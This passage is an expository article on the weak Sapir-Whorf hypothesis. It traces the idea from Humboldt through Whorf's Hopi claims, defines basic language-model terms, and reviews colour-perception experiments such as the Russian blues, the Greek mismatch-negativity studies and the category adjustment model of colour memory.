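# The Weak Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis in People and in Language Models

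## What does the weak Sapir-Whorf hypothesis claim?

The Sapir-Whorf hypothesis says that the language people use affects the way they think. It is named after the American linguists Edward Sapir (1884–1939) and his student Benjamin Lee Whorf (1897–1941). Textbooks usually distinguish two forms. The strong form, or linguistic determinism, holds that a language fixes or limits what its users can think. The weak form, or linguistic relativity, holds that a language influences its users' thinking without making other thoughts impossible. Few researchers now defend the strong form, but many experiments have tested the weak one. Now that language models write fluently in dozens of languages, researchers have also begun to ask whether the language a model reasons in affects its conclusions.

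### From Humboldt to a testable claim

The idea predates the name "Sapir-Whorf hypothesis". The Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt wrote in the early nineteenth century that the differences between languages are "not mere differences of sounds and signs but differences of the world views". In *Is There a Linguistic Relativity Principle* (1979), the German linguist Helmut Gipper compared this passage with one of Whorf's and found the same thought in both. But Humboldt added that what there is to know is independent of all languages, and that people approach it subjectively. His ideas reached American anthropology through Franz Boas and others, and *Wilhelm Von Humboldt and North American Ethnolinguistics* traces their influence to Whorf and beyond.

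According to *The immediate sources of the 'Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis'*, Sapir treated language as a product of culture in 1921, but by 1929 he saw it as a sort of template around which the rest of a culture takes shape. In the 1929 paper he wrote that the language habits of a community "predispose certain choices of interpretation", which is a much weaker claim than saying that they determine interpretation.

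Whorf worked for a fire insurance company, and his first examples came from its files. In *The Relation of Habitual Thought and Behavior to Language*, Whorf (1941) reported that people take great care around full gasoline drums but smoke and toss cigarette stubs around drums they call "empty", though these are perhaps more dangerous because they hold explosive vapour. He blamed the word, since "empty" can also mean null or inert. The psychologist Eric Lenneberg later objected that the story doesn't establish a causal link between the word and the smoking. That seems right, because gasoline vapour is invisible and a worker who had never heard the drums called "empty" might still have lit a cigarette.

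Whorf's general statements can be read as supporting either the strong or the weak form of the hypothesis. In *Science and Linguistics*, Whorf (1940) wrote that "we dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages" and called the terms of this arrangement "absolutely obligatory". But a page later he allowed that people with different languages can arrive at the same picture of the universe if their linguistic backgrounds "can in some way be calibrated".

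Neither Sapir nor Whorf ever formally stated a hypothesis, as the Max Planck Institute's overview *Whorfian hypothesis* points out; Whorf believed he was reporting something linguists had already discovered. The anthropologist Harry Hoijer coined the name in *The Sapir-Whorf hypothesis* (1954), a paper for a conference on Whorf's work. He meant to clarify the hypothesis, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism* remarks that he never stated it. He came closest when he called language "a way of defining experience for its speakers", and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against that. In the same year, Lenneberg and the psychologist Roger Brown made the idea testable by experiment. They asked whether a language's colour words are related to its speakers' ability to classify colours, which can be measured.

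### The dispute over Hopi time

Whorf's most famous example, Hopi, the language of a Pueblo people in northeastern Arizona, shows why that separation was necessary. In *An American Indian Model of the Universe*, published nine years after his death, Whorf (1950) wrote that Hopi "contains no reference to time, either explicit or implicit". He therefore saw no reason to assume that a Hopi who knew no other language thought of time as flowing smoothly out of a future, through a present, into a past. He instead described a division between the "manifested", which is everything that is or has been accessible to the senses, and the "manifesting", which includes the future and everything mental.

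Whorf claimed less in his other writings. In his 1940 essay, he called Hopi a "timeless language" but granted that it recognises psychological time. In his 1941 paper, he made a narrower point about counting. English speakers say "ten days" just as they say "ten men", although ten days can never be seen together as a group. According to Whorf, Hopi speakers say instead that someone stayed until the eleventh day. He suggested that the English habit leads people to picture time as a length made up of units, like a row of bottles.

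Whorf got most of his information from a single Hopi speaker who lived in New York. Gipper went to the reservation, and his material contradicts the sweeping claim at nearly every point. Hopi has nouns for intervals of time, and at least some of them take plurals and serve as the subjects of sentences. Its speakers use spatial words for time, as English speakers do. One of them gave Gipper expressions for "two months" and "three months" built from an ordinary number and a noun in the dual or plural. Other counts keep the noun in the singular, but that is weak evidence that Hopi speakers can't count units of time, since German speakers also say *fünf Fuss*, "five foot". *Hopi Time* (1983), by Gipper's student Ekkehart Malotki, documents Hopi time expressions in 677 pages, with chapters on units of time, telling time by the sun and stars, and the ceremonial calendar.

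Malotki's book refutes the claim that Hopi has no reference to time, and many linguists thought it settled the matter. But it does not refute quite everything Whorf said about the grammar. Malotki analysed the verb suffix *-ni* as a future tense. The linguist Bernard Comrie called the case against Whorf devastating but doubted this analysis, because the suffix has so many uses for wishes, commands and intentions that Hopi may have no tenses at all. John Lucy, a defender of Whorf, argued that Whorf had meant only that the Hopi concept of time differs from the English one. Gipper also concluded that Hopi time is different "in various aspects".

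Even if Whorf had described the grammar perfectly, he would have had very little evidence about Hopi thinking, because he inferred the thinking from the grammar and supported the inference with general remarks on Hopi ceremony and custom. He never tested how Hopi speakers remember an interval or estimate how long something took. Speakers of a language without tenses can keep track of time as well as anyone.

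### Strong, weak and banal

The labels "strong" and "weak" came into wide use after Whorf's death, partly through the linguist Julia Penn, who argued against the strong version in 1972. If a language fixed what people think, it would almost certainly put some thoughts out of their reach, yet people do think about things they have no word for, as scientists do in their work. Experiments also count against the strong version. If names fixed concepts, people who group objects under names differently should also judge the objects' similarity differently. *Linguistic relativity* (Wolff and Holmes, 2010), a review of the field, describes a study in which speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese grouped common storage containers under names in quite different ways but gave comparable answers when they judged how similar the containers were. French-speaking and Dutch-speaking Belgians, who share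 nearly the same culture, showed the same pattern.

The weak form has the opposite trouble: put loosely, it is too obviously true. The psychologist Steven Pinker collected five "banal" versions of it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces:

- People get much of their knowledge from reading and conversation, so language affects what they think.
- The wording of a sentence can frame an event and affect how people construe it.
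- The vocabulary of a language reflects what its speakers deal with and therefore think about.
- If "language" loosely means meanings, then language simply is thought.
- Among the many things people can think about, when they think about an object, is its name.

Nobody disputes any of these, but none of them is a reason to expect Greek and Korean speakers to think differently because of their grammar or vocabulary. The psychologists Paul Bloom and Frank Keil wrote that language obviously informs and persuades, since otherwise nobody would read their article. They challenged defenders of the weak hypothesis to say what it claims beyond that.

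The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi (2023) reviews the proposed answers in *Language-Thought Processes*. Bloom and Keil proposed that the *structure* of a language must have an effect, beyond the information its sentences carry. Khalidi objects that this would exclude some of the standard cases. Russian speakers have separate everyday words for light and dark blue, but having an extra word is barely a matter of structure, and knowing which shades it covers is itself information. He prefers the philosopher Peter Carruthers's formulation, that a language makes some thoughts more likely and more accessible. Earl Hunt and Franca Agnoli had already proposed a mechanism for this in 1991. Californian surfers have short words such as "hollow" for types of wave. Someone without the word has to hold a description of the wave in short-term memory, which has limited space. A surfer can instead retrieve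 the label from long-term memory, where space is plentiful, and so has more capacity left for the task.

To exclude ordinary communication, Khalidi requires that the effect come from mere competence in a language, and not from something the speaker has learned by means of it. A child who hears about global warming may start to switch off lights, but that effect comes from what the child was told. He then doubts whether this distinction holds, because the surfers speak the same English as everyone else in California, yet their case looks just like that of Russian speakers, who have two words for blue. If he is right, an effect of speaking Russian is one example of the effect of acquiring any frequently used set of concepts. This matters for how to classify such effects, but it leaves open whether they exist and whether a given difference between languages produces one.

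### A two-part schema

Whorf held that only the obligatory features of a language could establish habits of thought, since speakers can leave an optional distinction unmarked whenever they like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy builds this into a schema for any testable version of the hypothesis:

- *Linguistic part:* feature F is obligatory in language L1 but optional in language L2.
- *Psychological part:* speaking a language in which F is obligatory bears relation R to a cognitive effect C.

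R stands for the strength of the claim. It can mean that the language determines the effect, which is the strong form, or that the language slightly favours an effect that speakers can easily suppress. It can also mean a correlation, though a correlation alone is not an influence.

For example, a Spanish speaker addressing one person has to choose between two words for "you", the familiar *tú* and the formal *usted*. English speakers can express the same difference with a title or a first name, but they can also just say "you" without indicating formality. Here F is the marking of formality in address, L1 is Spanish and L2 is English. A possible C is alertness to social distance. Spanish speakers might notice sooner, or remember better, whether two people are on formal terms. To test this, an experimenter would need a task that doesn't involve addressing anyone, such as watching silent films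 of strangers meeting and later recalling who was reserved toward whom.

The two parts can fail separately. Grammarians could be right about the pronouns while both groups recall the films equally well. Or the groups' recall could differ for a reason unrelated to the pronouns. For example, growing up in a society with more formal manners might lead people both to pay more attention to manners and to keep the pronouns. The schema alone does not exclude this, so an experimenter who compares two populations must do so another way, for instance by testing groups that share a culture but differ in language.

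According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments on the hypothesis should draw properly on both linguistics and psychology, test obligatory features of language, state a clear hypothesis, and rule out the possibility that the effect lasts only while people are preparing to speak. Studies that meet all of these standards are hard to name, according to the entry.

### How a language might act on thought

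That last possibility comes from the psychologist Dan Slobin, who published *Thinking for speaking* in 1987 and developed the idea in the 1990s. To describe a scene, speakers have to pick out the details their language requires. English verbs carry tense, so English speakers must attend to when an event happened. Turkish speakers reporting a past event must indicate whether they witnessed it. Slobin called thinking for speaking "a special form of thought that is mobilized for communication" (quoted in Brown and Levinson, 2009, *Language as Mind Tools*). On his view, the effect fades quickly after speaking. Someone writing a letter in Spanish would consider how formal the relationship is, but an hour later would be no more alert to its formality than an English speaker.

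An eye-tracking experiment by Anna Papafragou and colleagues, which Wolff and Holmes report, found the pattern that Slobin's account predicts. English tends to put the manner of a movement into the main verb ("jog", "roll") and the path into other words, while Greek tends to do the reverse. English and Greek speakers watched short scenes of motion while a device recorded where they looked. When they knew they would have to describe the scene, the Greek speakers were much more likely than the English speakers to look at the path rather than the manner. When they only watched, the two groups looked at the scenes in largely the same way.

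English and Greek speakers differed at the very end of the scenes. With no description to prepare, English speakers now turned towards the path, while Greek speakers divided their attention between path and manner. Papafragou and colleagues suggested that the viewers were silently putting the scene into words to remember it, though nobody had asked them to, and were making up for what their verbs would leave out.

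Wolff and Holmes based their classification on this difference in timing. They reject two families of claims, that thought consists of words and that language determines the basic categories of thought, and find support for five others. Thinking for speaking is one of the five, and the other four differ in what language contributes and in whether it is active at the moment of thinking.

When people silently name what they see, the name can compete with what they perceive or remember. Wolff and Holmes call this "language as meddler". A name that fits the right answer makes the response quicker or more accurate, and a name that fits a wrong answer can make it slower or less accurate. The Russian blues are their main example. The standard check is verbal interference, in which participants repeat digits or do some other task that occupies their use of words. If the effect depends on silent naming,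 it should disappear during the task. The check matters because, as Daniel Casasanto recounts in *Linguistic Relativity* (2016), critics have long complained that experiments on language and thought are circular, since participants use language while taking the test.

Words can also work as tools ("language as augmenter"). If the first gear in a row of interlocking gears turns clockwise, one can work out which way the last gear turns by picturing the gears one by one, or by noticing that odd and even gears turn opposite ways and counting. The rule probably depends on words, and it is much faster. In an experiment by Gary Lupyan and colleagues, people learned which aliens to approach and which to avoid. They learned much faster when the two kinds had names, even though the pictures alone contained all the information they needed.

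Other effects would remain when no words are active. Years of marking a distinction might leave speakers with a lasting habit of attending to it, which Wolff and Holmes call "language as spotlight". For example, English nouns for objects take a plural, but Japanese nouns usually do not, a little like the English word "furniture". Several studies asked people whether a ceramic lemon squeezer was more like a wooden one or more like bits of ceramic. English speakers tended to choose by shape, and speakers of Japanese and Yucatec Maya by material. But later work found that speakers of languages like Japanese can think of regularly shaped objects as individual things. The lemon-squeezer question also has no correct answer, and Wolff and Holmes warn that people may fall back on words when they have nothing else to decide by. These results are therefore weaker evidence for a lasting habit than they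 first appear.

Lastly, using language may put people into a general way of thinking that outlasts the words ("language as inducer"). Holmes and Wolff showed people a picture of an object on a support, such as a potted plant on a pedestal, and then removed the support. With line drawings, people tended to miss small downward shifts of the plant, as if they had already imagined it falling. With realistic images, they missed these shifts much less often, unless they had first written a description of a scene, even a different one.

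The examples of the gears, the aliens and the potted plant concern what language does for anyone who has one. They give no reason to think that Spanish does it differently from English. Wolff and Holmes, discussing arithmetic, count an effect of language as linguistic relativity only if it differs from one language to another. Much of the evidence that people cite for the weak form does not meet this condition.

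In the third group of Wolff and Holmes's arrangement by timing, the thinking comes after the language. Khalidi gets this order backwards when he criticises the arrangement by arguing that language cannot influence a thought that is already over. His simpler division is still useful. It separates effects that need words to be active during the task or just before it from effects that come from associations built up over years. An experiment can tell the two apart using verbal interference, which should remove effects that rely on silent words and leave the lasting habits in place.

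### Some terms for language models

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. It first splits the text into *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A sentence often takes more tokens in a language that was rare in the model's training than in English. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand, and passes the list through a stack of *layers*, typically dozens. Each layer recomputes the list, drawing on the tokens that came before. The list for a given token at a given layer is a *hidden state*, so a text of 100 tokens in a model with 40 layers yields 4,000 hidden states. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the final layer to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

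Many current models write a long text, called the *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before they answer. The model takes its own trace as input while it continues, so anything in the trace can affect everything after it. A researcher who asks whether a model's thinking depends on a language can therefore examine both the hidden states, which are numbers and don't obviously belong to any language, and the trace, which is usually in a particular language.

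Language plays four roles in a language model. The *training text* is the writing the model learned from, which for most models contains far more English than any other language. The *input language* is the language of the question, the *reasoning language* is that of the reasoning trace, and the *output language* is that of the final answer. The last three can differ, as when a model receives a question in Swahili, reasons in English and replies in Swahili. An experimenter can vary each of these three separately without changing the model, whereas comparing Spanish speakers with English speakers means comparing different people, unless they are bilingual. Changing the training text, however, requires training another model.

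## Do colour words change how people see or remember colours?

Researchers have tested the weak hypothesis mainly on colour since Lenneberg and Brown chose it in 1954. Colour suits these tests because shades vary continuously, the boundaries between colour words differ across languages, and experimenters can measure the difference between two shades without using their names.

The best-known early result was evidence against Whorf's hypothesis. In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay compared the basic colour terms of 98 languages. A basic term is a common word that can apply to anything and doesn't name a shade of another colour, so "red" is one but "blond" and "scarlet" are not. Berlin and Kay found that languages have between two and eleven such terms and add them in a partly fixed order. A language with only three, for example, has words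 for roughly dark, light and red. Arbitrary divisions would not produce such an order, so the most likely explanation is that human vision makes some colours stand out and languages name those first. Akbarinia (2025) describes the scientific consensus as leaning towards "moderate universality", meaning that cultures share underlying patterns despite their differences.

Despite the common patterns, languages differ in their colour terms. Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has five basic colour terms, and one of them, *nol*, covers roughly green, blue and purple. Where English has only "blue", Russian has two basic terms, *sinij* for darker blues and *goluboj* for lighter ones. Berlin and Kay noted that Russian might exceed their maximum of eleven basic terms. The weak hypothesis is that such differences affect more than naming.

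Kay later found signs that they do. In 1984, he and Willett Kempton published a comparison of speakers of English and of Tarahumara, a language of northern Mexico with one word for green and blue. They showed people three chips from the green-blue range and asked which was the most different from the other two. English speakers exaggerated the difference between chips on opposite sides of the line between green and blue, and Tarahumara speakers did not. Kay and Kempton then repeated the test with English speakers, using a sliding cover so that people saw only two chips at a time. The experimenter remarked that the first chip was greener than the middle one, then showed the other pair and remarked that the third was bluer than the middle one. English speakers no longer exaggerated the difference when the middle chip had been the bluer of one pair and the greener of the other, so that its name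 could not settle the question.

*Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007) quotes two of Steven Pinker's objections to experiments of this kind. The first is that people asked to group three similar chips have little to go on, so they may use the names. The second is that people remember colours with handy names slightly better only because they stored a word as well as an image, and two fallible records are better than one. Neither result shows that the colours look different to them.

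### Russian blues

Winawer and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid both objections. On each trial, participants saw three blue squares, one above and two below, and pressed a key to show which of the lower two was identical to the upper one. The question had a correct answer. All three squares stayed in view until the participant responded, so there was very little to remember. The experimenters measured response time, which people seldom adjust on purpose.

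The colours came from a row of 20 blues running from light to dark. The wrong square was two steps away from the right one in "near" pairs and four steps away in "far" pairs. After the main task, each participant sorted the 20 colours into *goluboj* and *sinij*, or into "light blue" and "dark blue", which showed where that person drew the boundary. The average boundary was in almost the same place for English speakers (8.6 in the row of 20) and Russian speakers (8.7). English speakers can evidently draw the distinction, but they can also just say "blue", whereas Russian speakers have no single word for both and must choose. In the terms of the two-part schema, the distinction is obligatory in Russian and optional in English.

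Twenty-six Russian speakers and 24 English speakers from the Boston area took part, and the researchers analysed data from 21 of each. Everyone did the matching task three times, in random order: once on its own, once while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number, and once while remembering a four-by-four grid with four squares blacked out. The table gives average response times for near pairs, in milliseconds. "Advantage" is how much faster people were when the two colours lay on opposite sides of their boundary.

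| Second task | Russian speakers, opposite sides | Russian speakers, same side | Advantage, Russian speakers | Advantage, English speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 124 | 14 |
| Grid | 1,162 | 1,270 | 108 | 11 |
| Digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | −65 | 3 |

Russian speakers were about a tenth of a second faster across the boundary. This advantage remained with the grid task but disappeared with the digit task. The reversal in the last row could be chance. English speakers had no reliable advantage in any condition. Russian speakers also had no advantage with far pairs, which are easier. They took 998 milliseconds across the boundary and 999 on one side of it.

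These numbers fit the weak hypothesis closely, but the statistical evidence is not strong. In the most important comparison, the digit task cut the advantage by 189 milliseconds among Russian speakers and by 15 among English speakers. The p-value for this difference was 0.036, not far below the conventional limit of 0.05. With no second task, Russian speakers were also less accurate where they were faster, as one would expect if they had simply hurried. They got 87% of the near pairs right across the boundary and 93% on the same side. Winawer and colleagues argue against this explanation with two further analyses. The grid condition is perhaps better evidence against it, because the speed advantage there was nearly as large and accuracy was only about two percentage points lower across the boundary.

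### What verbal interference can show

The digits provide the verbal interference, and the grid is a control, since any second task might disturb performance. Winawer and colleagues had checked in a separate test that the two tasks were equally hard. People chose the right grid 95% of the time and the right number 96% of the time.

Because the digits removed the advantage, it probably came from words active during the task and not from a lasting change in how Russian speakers see blue. The speakers need not have used these words deliberately, since *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* points out that people may activate colour names spontaneously, without saying them even to themselves. *Effects of language on color discriminability* (Witthoft, Winawer and colleagues, 2003) had already reported a similar pattern in English speakers at the boundary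 between green and blue, where a verbal task reduced the advantage and a spatial task did not.

An effect that persists while people memorise digits may still depend on words, because digits evidently don't always block colour names. Sun, Gao and Zhang (2019), in *Categorical Perception of Color in Tracking Depends on Language*, found that people tracking moving coloured objects did better when the colours fell into different categories. Memorising eight digits left this benefit intact, but memorising colour words reduced it. However, someone holding "red" and "green" in mind is presumably also thinking of those colours, so it is hard to know whether the task interfered with the words or with the colours.

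### Repeating the Russian experiment

*Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes, 2020) reports two attempts to replicate the Russian advantage. Winawer and colleagues had shown each pair of colours only four times per condition and averaged over pairs. Martinovic and colleagues showed each pair 40 times in their first experiment to analyse each pair separately. They used only near pairs, and only 15 of the 20 blues because their monitor could not reproduce the other five.

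The first experiment compared 17 Russian speakers at the University of Aberdeen with 18 English-speaking students. The Russian speakers were no faster across the boundary between *sinij* and *goluboj* than on either side of it. But nearly all of them came from the Baltic states and had grown up bilingual, and seven of the English-speaking students had a first language other than English. Martinovic and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in Moscow with 20 Russian speakers who had learned English late or hardly used it, and again found no advantage at the boundary.

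In Moscow they also tested the boundary between *goluboj* and *zelënyj*, "green", where earlier studies had led them to expect an advantage. Pairs across this boundary had a different spread of response times, with more quick responses. But in the main statistical model, which accounts for some pairs being harder than others, the boundary made no difference here either. If the method barely detects the blue-green advantage, its failure to detect one between the two blues is weaker evidence that none exists.

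Martinovic and colleagues suggest an explanation of the original result that doesn't involve colour words. On a light background, two dark blues are harder to tell apart than two light blues with the same physical difference. Some of the same-side pairs in the Boston experiment consisted of two dark blues, which would have raised the average response time for same-side pairs. Such differences tend to be larger in people who respond slowly, and the Russian speakers in Boston were about 150 milliseconds slower than the English speakers. In Aberdeen, dark pairs did take longer.

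This could explain the 124-millisecond advantage, but not why it disappeared when the same people in Boston judged the same dark pairs while rehearsing digits. They were even slower during that task. If the dark pairs had produced the advantage, it should have remained during the digit task, as it did during the grid task. Martinovic and colleagues included no interference tasks, so their experiments don't bear on this part of the finding.

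The Moscow participants may also have answered too quickly for silent naming to affect their responses. They averaged under 600 milliseconds, about half the Boston group's time. In 2015, Christoph Witzel and Karl Gegenfurtner similarly found that people new to colour tasks, who took 750 to 850 milliseconds, responded faster at category boundaries, while a trained group that took 500 to 600 milliseconds did not. But the Aberdeen group averaged 734 milliseconds and still showed no advantage, and Martinovic and colleagues doubt that speed alone explains the discrepancy.

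In the sorting tasks, Russian speakers did differ from the controls. In Aberdeen, they switched from *sinij* to *goluboj* over a narrower range of shades than the controls needed to switch from "dark blue" to "light blue". The Russian boundary was also easy to move. When the experimenters in Moscow showed light blues more often than dark ones on a white background, people called more of the middle shades *sinij*, and when dark blues were more frequent, people called more of the middle shades *goluboj*. The same manipulation did not move the boundary between *goluboj* and green. Because the boundary between the two blues shifts with the shades a person has just seen, it seems unlikely to have reshaped that person's vision.

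### The right visual field and the Greek blues

The left hemisphere, which handles language in most people, is the first to process whatever lies to the right of where a person is looking. In 2006 Aubrey Gilbert, Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Richard Ivry asked English speakers to find the one square of a different colour in a ring of squares. People found it faster when its colour had a different name from the rest, such as a blue among greens, but mainly when it appeared on the right. This benefit disappeared when they had to do a verbal task at the same time.

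According to *Chromatic Perceptual Learning but No Category Effects without Linguistic Input*, infants and toddlers show the category effect in the right hemisphere rather than the left, and it appears in the left at about the age when children learn the relevant words. If so, children have colour categories before they have words for them, and the category effect later comes to depend on those words.

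The finding has not held up well. Martinovic and colleagues list four later studies that failed to reproduce the concentration of the effect in the right visual field, one of which Kay himself co-wrote. Witzel and Gegenfurtner suspect a general fault in this research. Experimenters choose pairs of colours that are equally far apart on a standard colour scale, but those distances may not match how easily people can tell the colours apart. A blue and a green could then be easier to distinguish than two greens for reasons that have nothing to do with their names.

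Guillaume Thierry and colleagues avoided that problem in a 2009 study by comparing Greek and English speakers on the same colours. Greek, like Russian, has two basic terms for blue, *ghalazio* for light and *ble* for dark. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp, rather than response times to the colours, while participants watched a series of coloured shapes and looked out for squares among the circles. Colour was irrelevant to this task. Most circles in a series were one colour, such as dark blue, but occasionally one was light blue.

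A rare stimulus of this kind tends to produce a dip in the brain's electrical signal, called the visual mismatch negativity, roughly 150 to 240 milliseconds after it appears. Many researchers take the dip as a sign that the brain has registered a change before the person attends to it. Among Greek speakers, the dip was larger for a switch between the two blues than for one between light and dark green. English speakers showed no such difference. Greek speakers also rate the two blues as less alike than English speakers do, according to *Neurolinguistic Relativity*, but ratings are open to Pinker's first objection. The brain response did not seem to be, and many researchers took it as the best evidence that language affects early vision. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* later used this response as the benchmark for an artificial network trained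 with Russian or English colour words.

One early objection was that the English speakers' brain responses suggested a different level of attention from the Greek speakers'. *Colour categories are reflected in sensory stages of colour perception* reports this objection, though the paper argues for category effects in early vision. Martinovic, Delov and colleagues raised a more serious challenge in *Cognition does not automatically influence perception* (June 2026), for which they ran three experiments with the same measure.

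In the first, 27 Russian speakers saw the same colours that Thierry and colleagues had used. The dip was small, and it was no larger for the blues than for the greens. Martinovic and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 0.30, which means the data were about three times as likely if there was no difference between blues and greens as if there was one. Lightness did affect the dip. A rare light colour among dark ones produced a clear dip, whether blue or green, but a rare dark colour among light ones did not.

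The second experiment tested 36 English speakers. English has one basic word for light and dark blue and one for light and dark green, but it distinguishes pink from red and yellow from brown. If names drove the dip, it should have been larger for the reds and yellows than for the blues and greens, but it was not. This is the least convincing of the three experiments, because the colours did not match the names well. Only 22% of participants called the colour meant to be red "red", while 28% called it "pink", and as many people called the colour meant to be brown "green" as called it "brown".

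The third experiment is the strongest evidence against the original interpretation. Twenty-five people saw series of reds interrupted by greens, and series of greens interrupted by reds. Red and green clearly belong to different colour categories, but switching between them produced no reliable dip when they were equally light and equally saturated. The dip appeared when the two colours also differed in luminance, the amount of light coming from the screen. Martinovic and colleagues conclude that the dip reflects contrast with the background and the way the visual system adapts to repeated contrast. Nerve cells respond less when they keep receiving the same stimulus, so a stimulus with a different contrast produces a stronger response.

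Contrast can't fully explain the Greek study, because Greek and English speakers saw the same colours and only the Greek speakers showed the difference. To explain that, Martinovic and colleagues point to the imprecision of the original estimate. The effect accounted for about 11% of the relevant variation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 27%, which is compatible with almost no effect. Nobody in their experiments spoke Greek, so they have not repeated the study exactly. But if the dip doesn't reflect the difference between red and green, it seems unlikely to be a dependable sign of the difference between *ghalazio* and *ble*.

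One recent result supports an effect of language on perception, though for objects rather than colours. *Electrophysiological evidence for a Whorfian double dissociation of categorical perception* describes an experiment in which English and Spanish speakers saw cups, mugs and two kinds of drinking glass that Spanish calls *copa* and *vaso*. The mismatch response distinguished only the objects that have different names in the person's native language. The objects appeared at the edge of the visual field, whereas Martinovic and colleagues placed their circles where people were looking. They accept that the measure may behave differently away from the centre of attention.

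### A model of colour memory

All of these experiments kept memory to a minimum. Experiments that rely on memory have given the weak hypothesis more support, and *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* (Cibelli, Xu and colleagues, 2016) proposes an explanation based on the category adjustment model, which the psychologist Janellen Huttenlocher and colleagues developed for other kinds of memory. On this model, a person who sees a colour stores both a record of the exact shade, which is accurate on average but imprecise, and the colour's category, such as "green". To recall the colour, the person combines the two, giving more weight to whichever is more certain.

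If numbers along a line stand for hues, the simplest version is a weighted average:

remembered hue = *w* × perceived hue + (1 − *w*) × category prototype

*w* = category variance / (category variance + perceptual variance)

The prototype is the best example of the category. The category variance measures how widely the category spreads around the prototype, and the perceptual variance measures how uncertain the person is about the exact shade. Suppose someone sees a hue of 40 in a category with its prototype at 50 and a variance of 100. If the perceptual variance is 25, *w* is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8, and the person remembers 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 42. If the perceptual variance rises to 100, perhaps because time has passed, *w* falls to 0.5 and the person remembers 45, which is closer to the prototype even though the category has not changed.

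The effect of a category boundary follows from this. Take a second hue of 34, which the person's language puts in a neighbouring category with its prototype at 24 and the same variance of 100. With a perceptual variance of 25, the person remembers this hue as 32. The two hues were 6 apart on the screen but are 10 apart in memory, so they are easier to tell apart. Now take a person with the same eyesight and perceptual uncertainty whose language has a single category for both hues, with its prototype at 50. This person remembers them as 37.2 and 42, only 4.8 apart.

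A colour near the boundary between green and blue partly fits both names, so the full version of the model calculates a remembered hue for each category and averages the two, giving more weight to the name that fits better.

Cibelli and colleagues tested this on 20 English speakers in Berkeley, who saw a coloured square and recreated its hue with a colour wheel. In the simultaneous condition, the original stayed on the screen while they adjusted their copy. In the delayed condition, they saw it for half a second, waited one second, and then worked from memory. After both tasks, they rated how good an example of "green" and of "blue" each hue was. Their errors were reliably larger after the delay. Cibelli and colleagues then compared four models of the errors: one with no category, one with green alone, one with blue alone, and one with both. They took the categories from the ratings, so the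 perceptual variance was the only number left to adjust in each model. The table gives each model's mean squared error, multiplied by 100,000, where lower is better.

| Condition | No category | Green only | Blue only | Green and blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 11 | 57 | 15 | 8 |
| Delayed | 99 | 160 | 61 | 42 |

The model with both categories fits best in each condition. Leaving the categories out makes the fit only slightly worse when the original is in view, but more than doubles the error after a single second without it.

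That experiment involved only English. To connect the model with the weak hypothesis, Cibelli and colleagues used older data that Debi Roberson and colleagues had collected from speakers of English, Berinmo and Himba, a language of Namibia. Participants saw a colour and shortly afterwards picked it out from a pair. In general, people did better when the two colours had different names in their own language. Berinmo speakers did better than English speakers with pairs on either side of the line between *nol* and *wor*, which covers roughly yellow, orange and brown. English speakers call all of those test colours green. They did better than Berinmo speakers with pairs on either side of the English line between green and blue, where every test colour is *nol*.

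Cibelli and colleagues built a version of the model for each language from its naming data and found that it reproduced the pattern. They then swapped the categories, for example by fitting the English version to the Berinmo speakers' choices. In all four comparisons, the version based on the speakers' own language fitted better, with an error roughly two to five times smaller. This check is useful because a model flexible enough to fit anything would have done as well with the wrong language's categories.

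The model also explains why two colours in the same category can be easier or harder to tell apart depending on which one a person saw first. In the earlier category with its prototype at 50, a person might have to choose between hues of 40 and 46 when *w* is 0.5. If the person first saw 46, the memory moves to 48, which is further from the wrong answer, 40, and the choice is easy. If the person first saw 40, the memory moves to 45, which is closer to the wrong answer, 46, than to the right one. Richard Hanley and Roberson had already found this asymmetry when they reanalysed data from all three languages.

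Cibelli and colleagues suggest that certainty could also explain the failed replications. When people see the colours clearly, the category hardly affects their judgement, and the effect may be too small to detect. This fits the Boston experiment, where the Russian advantage appeared only for the difficult pairs. But this explanation of the later failures is still a conjecture, because nobody has measured how certain the participants in Aberdeen or Moscow were. Without that measurement, one could explain away any negative result by saying that people must have seen the colours clearly.

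The model does not cover some findings. Cibelli and colleagues mention priming, in which something a person has just encountered affects their response to a colour. This effect does not follow naturally from a weighted average. The model also predicts only remembered hues and, from those, the chance of a correct choice. It does not predict response times, which the Russian and right-visual-field findings are based on.

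It also does not explain where the category comes from, and a category need not come from a word. Feibes, Loggia and colleagues, in *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement*, trained two monkeys for nine years to associate colours with the shapes of twelve objects, and attribute the animals' colour categories to that experience. A memory that drifts towards green is therefore not by itself evidence that language affected it. That evidence comes from the comparison between languages and from the Berkeley participants, most of whom said they had used words such as "teal" or "forest green" to remember the colour during the delay.

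### Seeing, remembering and deciding

Colour words might change how people see colours, how they remember them, or how they choose between answers about colours they have seen accurately.

The most direct way to test whether colour words change what people see is to measure the threshold, the smallest difference between two colours that a person can detect. If naming sharpened vision at the boundaries between colour categories, people should detect smaller differences there. Witzel and Gegenfurtner found no such improvement at the boundaries they tested. Korean has separate words for two kinds of green that English does not distinguish. *Language and Color Perception* reports that only Korean speakers show a category advantage at this boundary, although Korean and English speakers have the same thresholds. The advantage appears with differences that everyone can see, which suggests that the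 names help people respond to a difference but not detect it.

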